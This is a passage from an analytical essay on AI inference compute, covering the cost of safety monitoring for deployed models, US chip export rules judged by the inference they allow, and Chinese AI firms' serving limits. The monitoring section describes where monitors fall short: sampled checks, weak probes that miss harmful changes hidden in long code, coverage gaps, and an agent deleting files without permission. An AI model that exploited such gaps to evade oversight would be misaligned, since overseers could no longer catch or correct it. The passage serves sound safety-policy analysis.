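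chance = 1 − (1 − s × d)^n

A provider that checks 5% of sessions with a monitor that recognises 80% of bad ones has a 4% chance of catching a single bad session and an 87% chance of catching at least one of 50. This may be enough to discover that a new model often deletes files without permission. But it would almost certainly miss one person's attempt to get instructions for a weapon, and when it did catch something, it would usually be too late to prevent harm.

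The provider can instead check every session later, processing the day's transcripts when demand is low and in large batches that use the chips efficiently. Anthropic's peak-hour limits covered less than a fifth of the week, so there may be many cheaper hours for this work, though training competes for them.

The main drawback of delayed review is that harm may happen long before anyone reads the transcript. An agent that takes a step every ten seconds takes more than 4,000 steps in twelve hours, and in that time it could copy private data or damage a system. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something worrying. If staff can't rule out a serious violation within another 30 minutes, it expects them to pause the activity. Overnight review is too slow for such a target, but it suits harms that build up slowly, such as those from a customer gathering pieces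 of dangerous information over several weeks. An investigator looking for such harms may learn more from a month of transcripts than from any single exchange.

A provider that delays the expensive check should still run its probe live, because saving the activations for later would take a lot of storage. For the larger Gemma model, the activations would take about 377 kilobytes per token, based on the dimensions Cunningham and colleagues give and two bytes per number. That is more than ten times the size of Kimi K2.6's KV cache per token. Running the probe immediately takes almost no extra compute, and its results can be used to choose which sessions the overnight check covers first.

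OpenAI already combines immediate and delayed checks. It sometimes runs Safety Reasoner alongside a conversation so that the user doesn't have to wait, and can still intervene if the check finds something unsafe.

### Cheaper monitors and checks scaled to risk

A smaller monitor often loses little accuracy. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* compares two open safety models, one with about six times as many parameters as the other. On OpenAI's 2022 moderation test, both had an F1 score of 82.9%. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful items the monitor finds. On ToxicChat, a test based on real questions to a chatbot, the smaller model scored 79.9% and the larger one 79.3%. OpenAI also found that ordinary classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better than either model.

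More elaborate probes also bring only small gains. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) tested a probe that can stop early on high-confidence inputs and do more computation on uncertain ones. It often performed about as well as the full version while using little more compute than a linear probe. In the paper's comparisons, the bilinear probe, which is somewhat more complex than a linear one, scored between 0.7 points below and 1.6 points above it.

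These averages may hide the cases that matter most. Much of a standard moderation test consists of insults and threats, which a small model recognises easily. Detecting a harmful change hidden in a long program takes more understanding, and a monitor much weaker than the agent it watches may not follow what the agent is doing. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe stopped nearly as many jailbreaks as a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 but flagged more harmless scientific questions. If a provider used the probe alone, most of the false alarms would affect chemists and biologists.

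Combining monitors that make different mistakes can work better than using a bigger one. Cunningham and colleagues found that pairing the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than pairing two classifiers, although the probe adds almost no compute.

A provider could also save compute by not monitoring the model's reasoning, which is often longer than its answer. This seems unwise for agents. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) explains that monitoring a model's reasoning can reveal misbehaviour far more effectively than monitoring only its actions and outputs.

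Scaling checks to risk reserves the best monitors for the most dangerous work. A model that translates menus needs less checking than an agent that can run code and reach the internet. If agents used 30% of a provider's serving compute, a monitoring overhead of 20% on their work and 1% on everything else would come to 6.7% overall. If agents used 80%, the overhead would rise to 16.2%, so scaling checks to risk will help least at providers whose traffic comes mostly from agents.

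It also depends on the provider knowing in advance where the risk is. Before August 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its best models and on their reinforcement learning runs, which it considered its most dangerous work. But the Hugging Face incident began in a test of hacking skills. OpenAI now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as its earlier model Sol. For Astra, it requires monitoring of all work that uses tools.

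Providers can also reduce the amount of dangerous work they run. In the week after OpenAI moved Astra into more secure environments, the chips assigned to models of its class fell by 59.2%, while those assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. OpenAI did this for security rather than to save monitoring capacity, but the figures show that a developer can move many of its chips to other work within days. A provider without enough capacity to monitor all its agents could likewise run fewer of them and use the chips for safer requests.

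### The case for a required minimum

Competition gives each provider a reason to monitor less than it would like to. In a shortage, a provider that drops monitoring with a 20% overhead can immediately serve 20% more requests and take sales from more careful rivals, while much of any resulting harm falls on people who are not its customers. A minimum level of monitoring that applied to every provider would remove this advantage and still let them compete on price and quality.

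Voluntary promises about compute have a poor record. In a July 2023 post titled *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the compute it had secured so far to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team responsible had never received anything close to that amount and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. OpenAI dissolved the team that month, after both of its leaders left.

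The promise was also smaller than it sounded. The power of OpenAI's data centres grew more than ninefold in the two years after 2023, so a fifth of the 2023 amount would have been about 2% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. "Secured" may have included chips on order, which would raise the 2% figure somewhat. The promise concerned research, but a monitoring rule would have the same weakness if it set a percentage without saying what it was a percentage of and over what period.

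The main problem with a minimum-compute rule is that it rewards compute use over detection, and a better definition would not fix this. Under a 20% minimum, Anthropic's large single classifier, at about 36%, would have complied, but its newest system, at about 1%, would not, even though it seems to protect at least as well. Engineers would have had no reason to make monitors use less compute. A provider could also meet the minimum by running a poor monitor several times.

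A rule could instead require providers to detect a certain share of test cases without flagging too much harmless traffic. OpenAI's October 2026 account of its monitoring lists several methods an auditor could use, including tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current traffic, and attempts by testers to defeat the system. But tests work best for harms that people already understand. Providers can tune a monitor to a familiar test, and a monitor that detects past incidents may miss new kinds.

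For agents, a rule about coverage may therefore be more useful than a rule about spending or test scores. It would specify which kinds of work a provider must monitor and how quickly someone must respond to an alert. OpenAI's August 2026 policy, for example, covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. Such a policy is easy to check because an auditor only needs to know whether each run had a monitor. OpenAI acknowledges that its earlier monitoring did not cover all inference and training runs with tools, and an auditor could have found that gap without judging how good the monitors were. However, a provider could comply with a coverage rule by using a probe that almost never raises an alarm.

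Small providers would find any of these rules harder to meet. Responding to alerts within 30 minutes at any hour means keeping someone on duty 168 hours a week, which takes at least five full-time employees before allowing for holidays. A large developer can spread that cost over millions of customers, while a company that hosts open-weight models on a few dozen servers can't. The smaller company also has to train a new probe for each model it hosts, or pay for a classifier that uses more compute.

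Shared tools can reduce this burden. OpenAI released its two gpt-oss-safeguard models for anyone to download and use. They work from a written policy, so a small host doesn't need thousands of training examples. The host still needs chips to run them, and OpenAI warns that they can take a lot of time and compute. A rule could also exempt hosts of weak models, where the possible damage is smaller. Exempting a small company that hosts a very capable model would be harder to justify, because the danger depends far more on the model and its tools than on the company's size. Strict rules for hosts may also push some users to run open-weight models on their own chips, where nobody monitors them.

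A minimum level of monitoring would need to apply during a shortage, when providers are most tempted to cut it. Providers could still postpone overnight reviews until a day with less demand, but not live checks on agents. A provider without enough chips to run both its agents and their monitors would have to accept less work or raise its prices.

American policy may soon address some of this. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). These deadlines implement voluntary commitments that the six companies signed with President Trump in September, so they don't bind the many smaller firms that host models.

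Auditors will need inference capacity too. METR's $400,000 bill was for one incident at one company, and regular audits of six companies could use many times as many tokens. If the standards don't guarantee that capacity, auditors will depend on usage limits set by the companies they are auditing.

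## Judging chip export rules by the inference they allow

Governments also influence who gets inference capacity. The United States requires a licence for exports of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries, and since November 2026 its rules have also covered chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Most of these rules classify chips by how fast they do arithmetic. Speed is a reasonable guide to a chip's value for training, but a chip's capacity to run agents depends at least as much on its memory. Two rules that are equally strict about arithmetic speed can therefore allow very different amounts of inference.

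### From fast chips to rented chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the export rules. Its October 2022 rule required a licence for any chip that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes (GB) per second or more and whose speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, was at least 4,800.

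Nvidia could avoid the rule by keeping a chip below either threshold. It sold China the H800, which Allen's *Written Testimony* describes as a degraded H100 developed to comply with the rule. The H800 had slower links than the H100 but the same arithmetic speed and memory. Heim and Huang's *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss* therefore dates the real restrictions to October 2023, when BIS dropped the condition about links.

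The 2023 rule measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is speed in trillions of operations per second times bit length, at whichever precision gives the highest result. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The rule also measured performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, so that companies couldn't avoid the controls by selling many small, fast chips. The strictest controls applied from a TPP of 4,800, or from 1,600 if the density was at least 5.92. A second tier covered slower data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

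Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just below the second tier. Lennart Heim, a compute policy researcher, said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* that Nvidia had "maxed out the specifications that are not controlled", namely memory bandwidth.

BIS first controlled memory in December 2024. It required a licence for stacks of high-bandwidth memory that move more than 2 GB per second per square millimetre of area, which covered every stack then in production. But the rule applied only to memory sold separately, for example to a company building its own AI chips, so Nvidia could still sell the same memory as part of an H20.

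The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published in the last days of the Biden administration, would have extended licensing to the whole world. Most countries were in a middle tier, and each could have imported up to 790 million TPP (about 50,000 H100s) through 2027. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes the aim as keeping those countries at least a generation behind the best models. The cap had a large gap as a limit on inference because H20s didn't count towards it, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS repealed it in November 2026.

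In April 2025, Nvidia told investors that the US government now required a licence to export to China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. By August, the government was allowing sales in return for a 15% fee (Miller, Heim and Schneider, 2025).

### The H20 compared with the H100 and H200

The H20 has about 15% of the H100's 8-bit speed but about 19% more memory bandwidth. The H200 has the H100's speed with more and faster memory. The table compares the three chips, and its last three rows apply the earlier formulas to a server with eight of each, running Kimi K2.6 on perfect hardware and software:

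| | H20 | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trillion 8-bit operations per second | 296 | 1,979 | 1,979 |
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 | 15,832 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 4.0 | 3.35 | 4.8 |
| Memory (GB) | 96 | 80 | 141 |
| Time to read 8,000 new tokens | 300 ms | 45 ms | 45 ms |
| Agent sessions of 128,000 tokens that fit | 60 | 31 | 140 |
| Output tokens per second for those sessions | 2,100 | 1,300 | 4,800 |

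For training, a developer would need nearly seven H20s to match the arithmetic speed of one H100. The H20 is at the same disadvantage in prefill, when the model reads its input. But with only a few users, the speed of decode, when the model generates its output, depends on how fast the server loads the model's parameters. This takes 15.6 ms on the H20 server and 18.7 ms on the H100 server. The difference fits the claim in SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips* that one of Nvidia's three new chips for China, presumably the H20, was over 20% faster than the H100 at inference.

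The advantage grows with long sessions because the H20 also has more memory. Once Kimi's parameters are loaded, the H20 server has 268 GB left for KV caches and the H100 server has 140 GB. Both can read their entire memory in about 24 ms, but the H20 server produces a token for nearly twice as many sessions with each read. Kimi's attention calculations slow the H20, so it produces about 60% more tokens than the H100 rather than nearly twice as many.

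The H20 loses this lead when the workload includes a lot of prefill. With short requests and entirely new input, arithmetic speed limits both servers, and the H20 server produces about 2,200 output tokens per second, compared with 14,700 for the H100 server.

Agents fall between these cases. Suppose an agent with a history of 128,000 tokens reads 2,000 new tokens and writes 413, the median reply in AgentX. This takes about 0.5 seconds of the H20 server's time and 0.4 seconds of the H100's. With Epoch AI's corrections for real hardware, the two servers take about the same time. So an H20 can do roughly as much of this agent work as an H100, although its TPP is only 15% as high. It can do even more if the provider runs prefill on other chips with faster arithmetic.

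### What each kind of limit misses

Separate limits on arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth would cover both the H20 and Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card. A speed limit alone misses chips like the H20, which are slow at training but run long agent sessions well. The RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,300, above the main threshold of 2023, but its ordinary memory has only a quarter of the H20's bandwidth, so a bandwidth limit alone would miss it. A company could use such cards to train small models or to handle prefill for a group of H20s.

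Even together, those two limits leave out memory capacity. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 and 43% more bandwidth, but an H200 server can hold 4.5 times as many long sessions of Kimi K2.6. The model's parameters take up most of an H100 server's memory, so nearly all the memory the H200 adds is available for caches. The gap would be much smaller for a model that takes up a tenth of the server's memory.

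### The rule on the H200

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the controls in January. BIS now reviews licence applications for exports to China and Macau case by case if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. It previously refused such applications by default. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X meet both limits, but Nvidia's Blackwell chips do not. Exporters must report a chip's memory capacity and link speed, but the rule doesn't limit either.

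CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts the H200's processing power at more than six times that of the H20, which Nvidia could sell China before. For long agent sessions, the H200's advantage is only about 2.3 times, according to the table above. Someone who compares only processing power would therefore overestimate how much inference the rule change added and underestimate how much China could already do with H20s.

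The rule also limits the total TPP of each product exported to China and Macau to half of what the seller has shipped to customers for use in the United States. This cap doesn't shrink when American buyers move on to newer chips, because it is based on all shipments since the product came out.

Another condition could matter more in a shortage. The exporter must certify that sales to China won't delay American customers' orders for any of its advanced chips or divert factory capacity from chips for the United States. The think tank IFP had warned that making Hopper chips such as the H200 for China would reduce production of Blackwells if supply was tight, because both need the same memory, processors and packaging. The certificate mentions the factories that make processors but not those that make memory, although memory had become the larger bottleneck. An exporter would still have trouble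 showing that its sales to China delayed no American orders while American customers were waiting for newer chips.

### Limits on renting chips abroad

For years Chinese companies could rent chips they weren't allowed to buy. BIS concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its export rules did not cover providing computing power over the internet, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that BIS began mapping these rentals after the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, drew attention to them.

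The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if the sender knows that the data centre will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to companies that have their headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

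According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a significant volume means more than 12 million TPP, or about 757 H100s. The limit applies to a single data centre or to a group of sites that share resources and balance work as a unified whole.

BIS says it wants to prevent the use of such computing power for "training or running" advanced models, so the rule clearly covers inference. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems. A data centre could in principle move exempt chips to chatbots or agents overnight, so enforcing the limits of the exemption depends on knowing what customers run.

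BIS also added a licence requirement for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. American companies that ship chips to their own data centres there are exempt if the exporter reports the sales.

The threshold fits training better than inference. A large training run would put a site far over the limit, while a company can serve customers from many small sites. Whether those sites count as linked may depend on details such as whether one system assigns requests to all of them. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the firm's analysis, reports that Chinese developers may respond by training at home and running inference overseas.

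Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags* that Chinese companies still have at least one legal route, which is to build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. They estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. For comparison, OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

Part of their evidence is a mismatch in trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times more servers by value from Taiwan than Taiwan reports shipping to China, because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it went first. The category includes ordinary servers, as they acknowledge, but prices of around $400,000 per server suggest that many contain AI chips. The gap is good evidence that chips reach China through third countries, but it doesn't establish the 1.5-gigawatt figure, which also rests on private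 data.

### The case that inference makes controls more valuable

If every use of AI takes a lot of compute, a country with a tenth of another's chips can run about a tenth as many agents, even if its model is just as good. When people thought of AI mainly as a matter of training, a shortage of chips seemed to mean only a delay. A country could train a model more slowly, or copy someone else's, and then use it as widely as it liked.

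Before agents became common, Ord noted in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that if each task takes a hundred times as much inference, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies of a model. Stolen or freely downloaded parameters are therefore worth less to anyone short of chips.

The essay also gives a rule of thumb for how far inference can replace training:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

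By this rule, a developer with a tenth of a rival's training compute (one order of magnitude less) could match the rival's results by using 10^(1 ÷ 0.7), or about 27, times as much inference on each task. Chips that could have run a million agents would then run about 37,000. That may be plenty to design a weapon or attack a power grid, but it's far too few to do work across an economy. Ord also warns that many methods of using extra inference stop helping after a point.

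A developer that can run too few agents to serve waiting customers also earns less from the model it has already trained, so it has less money for chips and experiments.

A shortage of inference capacity also slows training, because reinforcement learning uses inference to generate the model's attempts at tasks. Generating these attempts can take more than half of a run's operations, so the effect on training is the best argument for controlling chips like the H20. IFP's *The H20 Problem* argues that inference chips have become critical to developing the best models, both for reinforcement learning and for generating training data. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* similarly criticises the controls for concentrating on training hardware.

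Export controls also cost the seller less in a shortage. When every chip has a waiting buyer, a chip that Nvidia can't sell to China goes to someone else, so the world has about as much inference capacity as before. In a glut, Nvidia might make fewer chips instead, and the company and its suppliers would lose revenue.

### The case that inference weakens them

In one respect, Ord expects export controls, data centre monitoring and rules that make cloud companies identify their customers to become less effective at limiting the spread of AI, because many sites and providers can share the work of serving models.

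Inference can be spread across many small sites, which is a good objection to rules that target large clusters, such as the 12 million TPP threshold. The objection is weaker against a limit on the total number of chips, because splitting 10,000 chips among a hundred sites doesn't increase the amount of inference they can run. Splitting them does make them easier to hide, and it lets a country use computing power that was too scattered for training. *Ban the H20* makes this last point about China's fragmented data centres, although it argues for tighter controls.

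Older chips are also more useful for serving than for training the largest models. But an H100 has far less agent capacity than a GB300, so a country with many old chips might have enough capacity for translation and simple questions and still have too little for agents that use the largest models.

Efficiency gains may be a bigger problem for the controls. If better models and software let the same chips do 8 to 9 times as much work of a fixed quality each year, a country with a tenth of another's chips can do what the other could do about 13 months earlier. A policy meant to keep a particular ability out of reach, such as finding software flaws automatically, would therefore work only for a limited time. A policy meant to preserve a lead would be less affected, since the country with more chips can use the same improvements. The lead would shrink only if scarcity made the other country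 improve faster.

In *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*, Anton Leicht argues that American controls aimed narrowly to disrupt China's pursuit of the most advanced AI capabilities. He reasons that the H20 does not by itself enable a company to develop models with those capabilities, so a ban goes beyond that aim and risks upsetting a situation that already favours the United States. He acknowledges that the line between training and inference is blurred. Reinforcement learning has since blurred it further, because a developer can use H20s to generate the model's attempts at tasks and a smaller number of faster chips to update the model. His wider argument that each new restriction should have a clear aim still holds.

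Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, makes a different objection, that tighter controls would push China to make its own chips and end its dependence on American ones. Two scenarios in Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, show how much depends on whether this is true. They estimate how many times more compute the United States would have in 2030 than Chinese firms could use:

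| American policy | China's chip production stays weak | China's chip production grows well |
|---|---|---|
| Let Chinese firms rent from American cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Enforce strict controls on chips and rentals | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls widen the gap in both columns. But if the controls caused Chinese production to grow, the right comparison is between the top left and bottom right cells, and the gap is 5 times in both. Huang probably overstates how much the controls increase Chinese production, because China has pursued self-reliance under both loose and tight controls. The short-term gain is also less doubtful, since Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement would raise the gap in 2027 from 6 times to 12.

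Heim and Sihao Huang also caution against judging controls by early results. Developers can keep using chips they bought before a rule took effect, so a good new model released soon afterwards is weak evidence that the rule has failed. The same caution applies to inference, but a shortage of serving capacity may show up sooner because the number of users can grow several-fold within a year.

### Converting a rule into agents

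TPP doesn't show how much AI a rule would let a country use. A rough conversion takes five steps:

1. Find out which chips the rule allows and how many. If the limit is in TPP, divide it by each chip's TPP.
2. Choose a model and a typical request, and calculate the output tokens per second for each chip.
3. Multiply by the number of chips, the share that is running and the share used for serving.
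4. Calculate how many agent sessions each chip can hold at an acceptable speed, and multiply by the same three numbers.
5. Repeat the calculation without the rule, and subtract.

Step 1 already reveals a lot about the rental threshold of November 2026. The table shows what one data centre could run within 12 million TPP if it used all its chips to serve Kimi K2.6 to agents with 128,000 tokens of history. It assumes perfect hardware, and the GB300s are in 72-chip racks:

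| Chip | Chips within the limit | Agent sessions | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 757 | 2,900 | 120,000 |
| H200 | 757 | 13,200 | 450,000 |
| GB300 | 200 | 12,400 | 350,000 |
| H20, if it counted | 5,067 | 38,000 | 1.3 million |

The same limit allows more than four times as many agents on H200s or GB300s as on H100s. The H20 appears to fall outside the rule's chip categories, so a data centre could probably rent out any number of them. If H20s did count, the limit would still allow about 13 times as many sessions on them as on H100s. A threshold in gigabytes of memory would track the capacity for long agent sessions more closely, but it would be a poor measure of training capacity.

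Even the larger numbers are small compared with the 30 to 170 million agents that Li and Bye expect the world's chips to support by the end of 2027. A single data centre just under the limit could run about 12,000 agents on GB300s, but a hundred unlinked ones could run more than a million. The definition of linked data centres may therefore affect inference capacity more than the exact threshold does.

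Estimating how much inference the H200 rule allows takes all five steps. Suppose, using a made-up round number, that Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, so that it could send up to 500,000 to China. If it sent all 500,000, 90% of them were running, and Chinese companies used half of the running chips to serve customers, that would be 225,000 chips. At 17.5 sessions each, they could hold about 3.9 million agents.

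At their full stated bandwidth, those chips would produce about 135 million output tokens per second. Epoch AI inferred from real tests that chips achieve 30% of stated bandwidth, which would reduce the total to about 40 million tokens per second, or 10 per agent. Speculative decoding might triple both figures.

The last step depends on what would happen without the exports. If Chinese companies could buy the same number of H20s instead, those would hold about 1.7 million agents, so the H200 rule would add 2.2 million. If they could otherwise rent H200s abroad, the rule might add very few. Smuggled chips and chips made in China also need to be counted in both cases, with and without the exports, and their numbers are usually the least certain.

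The choice of model can change the result as much as the choice of chip. Li and Bye's estimates imply that the same chips can run at least 30 times as many agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro as on Claude Fable 5. An official who wants to limit use of the best models should therefore repeat the calculation for a model of that size, while an official who worries about large numbers of moderately capable agents should use a smaller model. Officials also need to recalculate a fixed threshold regularly, because each new generation of chips and models changes how many agents it allows.

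## Assessing how limited serving capacity affects Chinese AI companies

Chinese developers make some of the world's best models, but American export controls restrict the chips they can use to run them. That makes China the best available test of how much serving capacity matters. If limited capacity holds Chinese companies back severely, we would expect them to turn customers away, charge high prices, sell less abroad than the quality of their models would suggest, and design models that take little compute to serve. The test is imperfect because these companies also have less money than their American rivals and a very different home market.

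### Rationing since 2024

Chinese companies were rationing AI well before the worldwide shortage of 2026. In June 2024, Fortune (2024), citing The Information, reported that several were doing so because they lacked chips, and that the livestreaming platform Kuaishou had to limit how many people used its AI. DeepSeek reportedly suspended paid top-ups for its API in early 2025. In January 2026, Z.ai, also called Zhipu, cut new sign-ups for its coding plan to 20% of their previous level because existing users were having performance problems, according to *Computing constraints force China’s Zhipu to restrict sign-ups for AI coding service*. Z.ai also promised to crack down on "malicious" use, so some of the strain may have come from abuse.

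Moonshot AI paused new subscriptions within days of releasing Kimi K3 in mid-July, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026). K3 had beaten the best American models on some benchmarks, and Moonshot said that two days of demand had brought it close to the limit of its capacity. Existing subscribers kept their access, and Moonshot planned to admit new ones in stages as it added chips. Many users found K3 noticeably slower than its American rivals. Processing too many requests in each batch would cause that, but so could the model's size.

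OpenAI and GitHub have also had to limit access after surges in demand, so a pause doesn't by itself show that Chinese companies are worse off. But they probably find it harder to get out of a shortage. Anthropic ended its peak-hour limits by renting a whole data centre from SpaceX, and few Chinese developers could find anything similar at home.

China is short of chips that can serve large models well, but some of its less advanced chips still sit idle. Amanda Liang (2026), in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, attributes their low use to incompatible software, poor scheduling and weak coordination between owners and users. In Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*, a manager at a Shanghai network company says that "surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time".

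### How much compute goes to customers

Lin Junyang (Justin Lin) was technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models when he spoke at a Beijing conference on 10 January 2026. He said that meeting delivery requirements "already consumes the vast majority of our compute", as translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, while OpenAI and others put a huge amount of theirs into research on their next models. He guessed that the United States had 10 to 100 times as much compute.

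Two smaller developers, by contrast, spent most of their compute budgets on research. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute and $38 million on inference in the first nine months of 2025, while Z.ai spent $183 million and $9 million in the first half of the year. Inference therefore made up 21% of MiniMax's compute spending and 5% of Z.ai's.

Lin could still be right about Alibaba, a cloud company with a large and varied customer base. Z.ai's figures also end just before it released GLM-4.5, a model for coding and agents, so the share it devoted to serving had probably risen a lot by the time it restricted sign-ups. It's unclear whether Lin's "delivery" includes work such as adapting models for particular customers. His remark is good evidence that work for customers was crowding out research at Alibaba, but weak evidence about the whole industry.

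DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in July 2026 that "the biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources", according to minutes described in Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. A longer transcript spread online, but *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) describes its contents only as comments "widely attributed" to Liang. A founder raising money also has a reason to say that the company lacks only resources.

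### Prices fell while use grew

Price cuts in the first half of 2026 count against the prediction of high prices. *중국 AI 컴퓨팅 파워 '보편화' 급물살...2년 새 토큰 호출량 1천 배 폭발* (2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua, describes a round of cuts that began in May. DeepSeek cut the API price of V4 Pro by three quarters, and the three big telecom companies started selling token plans. One Beijing resident was paying about 60 yuan ($9) a month for a cloud phone service with an AI agent and 50 million tokens.

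Xinhua also gives official figures for average daily token use in China, which rose from 100 billion in early 2024 to 100 trillion at the end of 2025 and passed 140 trillion in March 2026. The March figure is about 1.6 billion tokens per second, roughly a third of Exponential View's estimate for the world. If the two counts are comparable, China processed a third of the world's tokens with about a tenth of the world's AI compute, plus whatever its companies rented abroad. Chinese tokens must then have taken much less compute on average, perhaps because more of them came from small models. A shortage of advanced chips has evidently not prevented very wide use of AI that needs little compute.

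Prices may since have begun to rise. Chen (2026), in *Chinese AI firms shift toward monetization*, reported in August that leading developers were said to be raising prices and introducing commercial licences. Chen attributes this to developers wanting better returns on their growing investments, a motive they could have without a shortage of capacity. Nuying Huang (2026), in *China's AI data center token costs hinge on access to advanced GPUs*, describes an analysis that found that restricted access to high-end chips adds more to the cost of Chinese tokens than any other factor. Companies can therefore charge low prices despite high costs, but only while investors or other businesses cover the difference.

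### Why revenue is low

Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Cheryl Wu of GovAI, another research organisation, estimated the annualized AI revenue of six leading Chinese companies in October 2026. Stewart gives the figures:

| Company | Annualized AI revenue |
|---|---|
| ByteDance | $4.0 billion |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion |
| Z.ai | $1.8 billion |
| Moonshot | $1.0 billion |
| DeepSeek | $1.0 billion |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion |
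| All six | $11.0 billion |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | $105 billion |

The six companies together earn about 10% of what the two American companies earn. China also has about 10% of the world's AI compute, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because OpenAI and Anthropic have only a small part of the American total. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, compared with 2.9 million for OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Even if the six companies had only half of China's chips, they had about a third as much compute as the two American companies, and they now earn a tenth as much. Some of that gap comes from older chips that run agents poorly, and some from the many chips OpenAI and Anthropic have added since. But the gap also suggests that Chinese companies earn less from each chip.

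Competition and customer habits in China partly explain this. Bamboo Works' *Where China’s AI models really make money* describes a market in which companies attract users with free or very cheap access and earn money from cloud services and project contracts. Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, said at the January conference that American businesses are more willing to pay for such tools. Yao thinks building a business on them purely within China is so hard that many teams look for customers abroad.

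Foreign developers do use Chinese models. Evli, citing Bloomberg, reports that these models' share of OpenRouter use rose from around 20% in June 2025 to 48% a year later. OpenRouter's users are a small, price-conscious part of the market, so the share elsewhere may be much smaller. A January 2026 Economist article, *Chinese AI models are popular. But can they make money?*, attributes Chinese AI companies' low revenue partly to distrust and bans in other countries. A bank that refuses to send data to a Chinese company may still run Qwen on an American server, which gives Alibaba a user but no revenue.

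Moonshot was probably limited by both weak demand and a lack of chips, at least for a few weeks. Weak demand alone would not explain why it stopped selling subscriptions. If a lack of chips had been the only problem, it could have raised the price until the queue disappeared. It may have kept the price down because other companies would soon be able to serve the same model.

Money also limits Chinese AI companies. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* projects that 13 of them will spend $139 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, compared with around $800 billion for American companies. The combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. Low revenue leaves less money for chips, and fewer chips limit revenue, so one can't tell from a single year's accounts whether the low revenue or the chip shortage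 came first.

Rhodium Group reports that Tencent's investment trended down in 2025 because it had trouble getting AI chips. Alibaba, which can produce its own chips and has better access to data centres abroad, did not have the same problem. Tencent was not short of money that year, so the decline is some of the best evidence that chip supply directly limited a large Chinese company.

### Huawei's chips and their memory

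Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that it made 800,000 in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 chips are equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of the 23 million that Nvidia's output for the year represents. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the main bottleneck. Epoch AI's estimate of the 2026 mix shows how Huawei gets around it:

| Chip | Number | Source of memory | Bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
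|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower Chinese memory | 1.6 |
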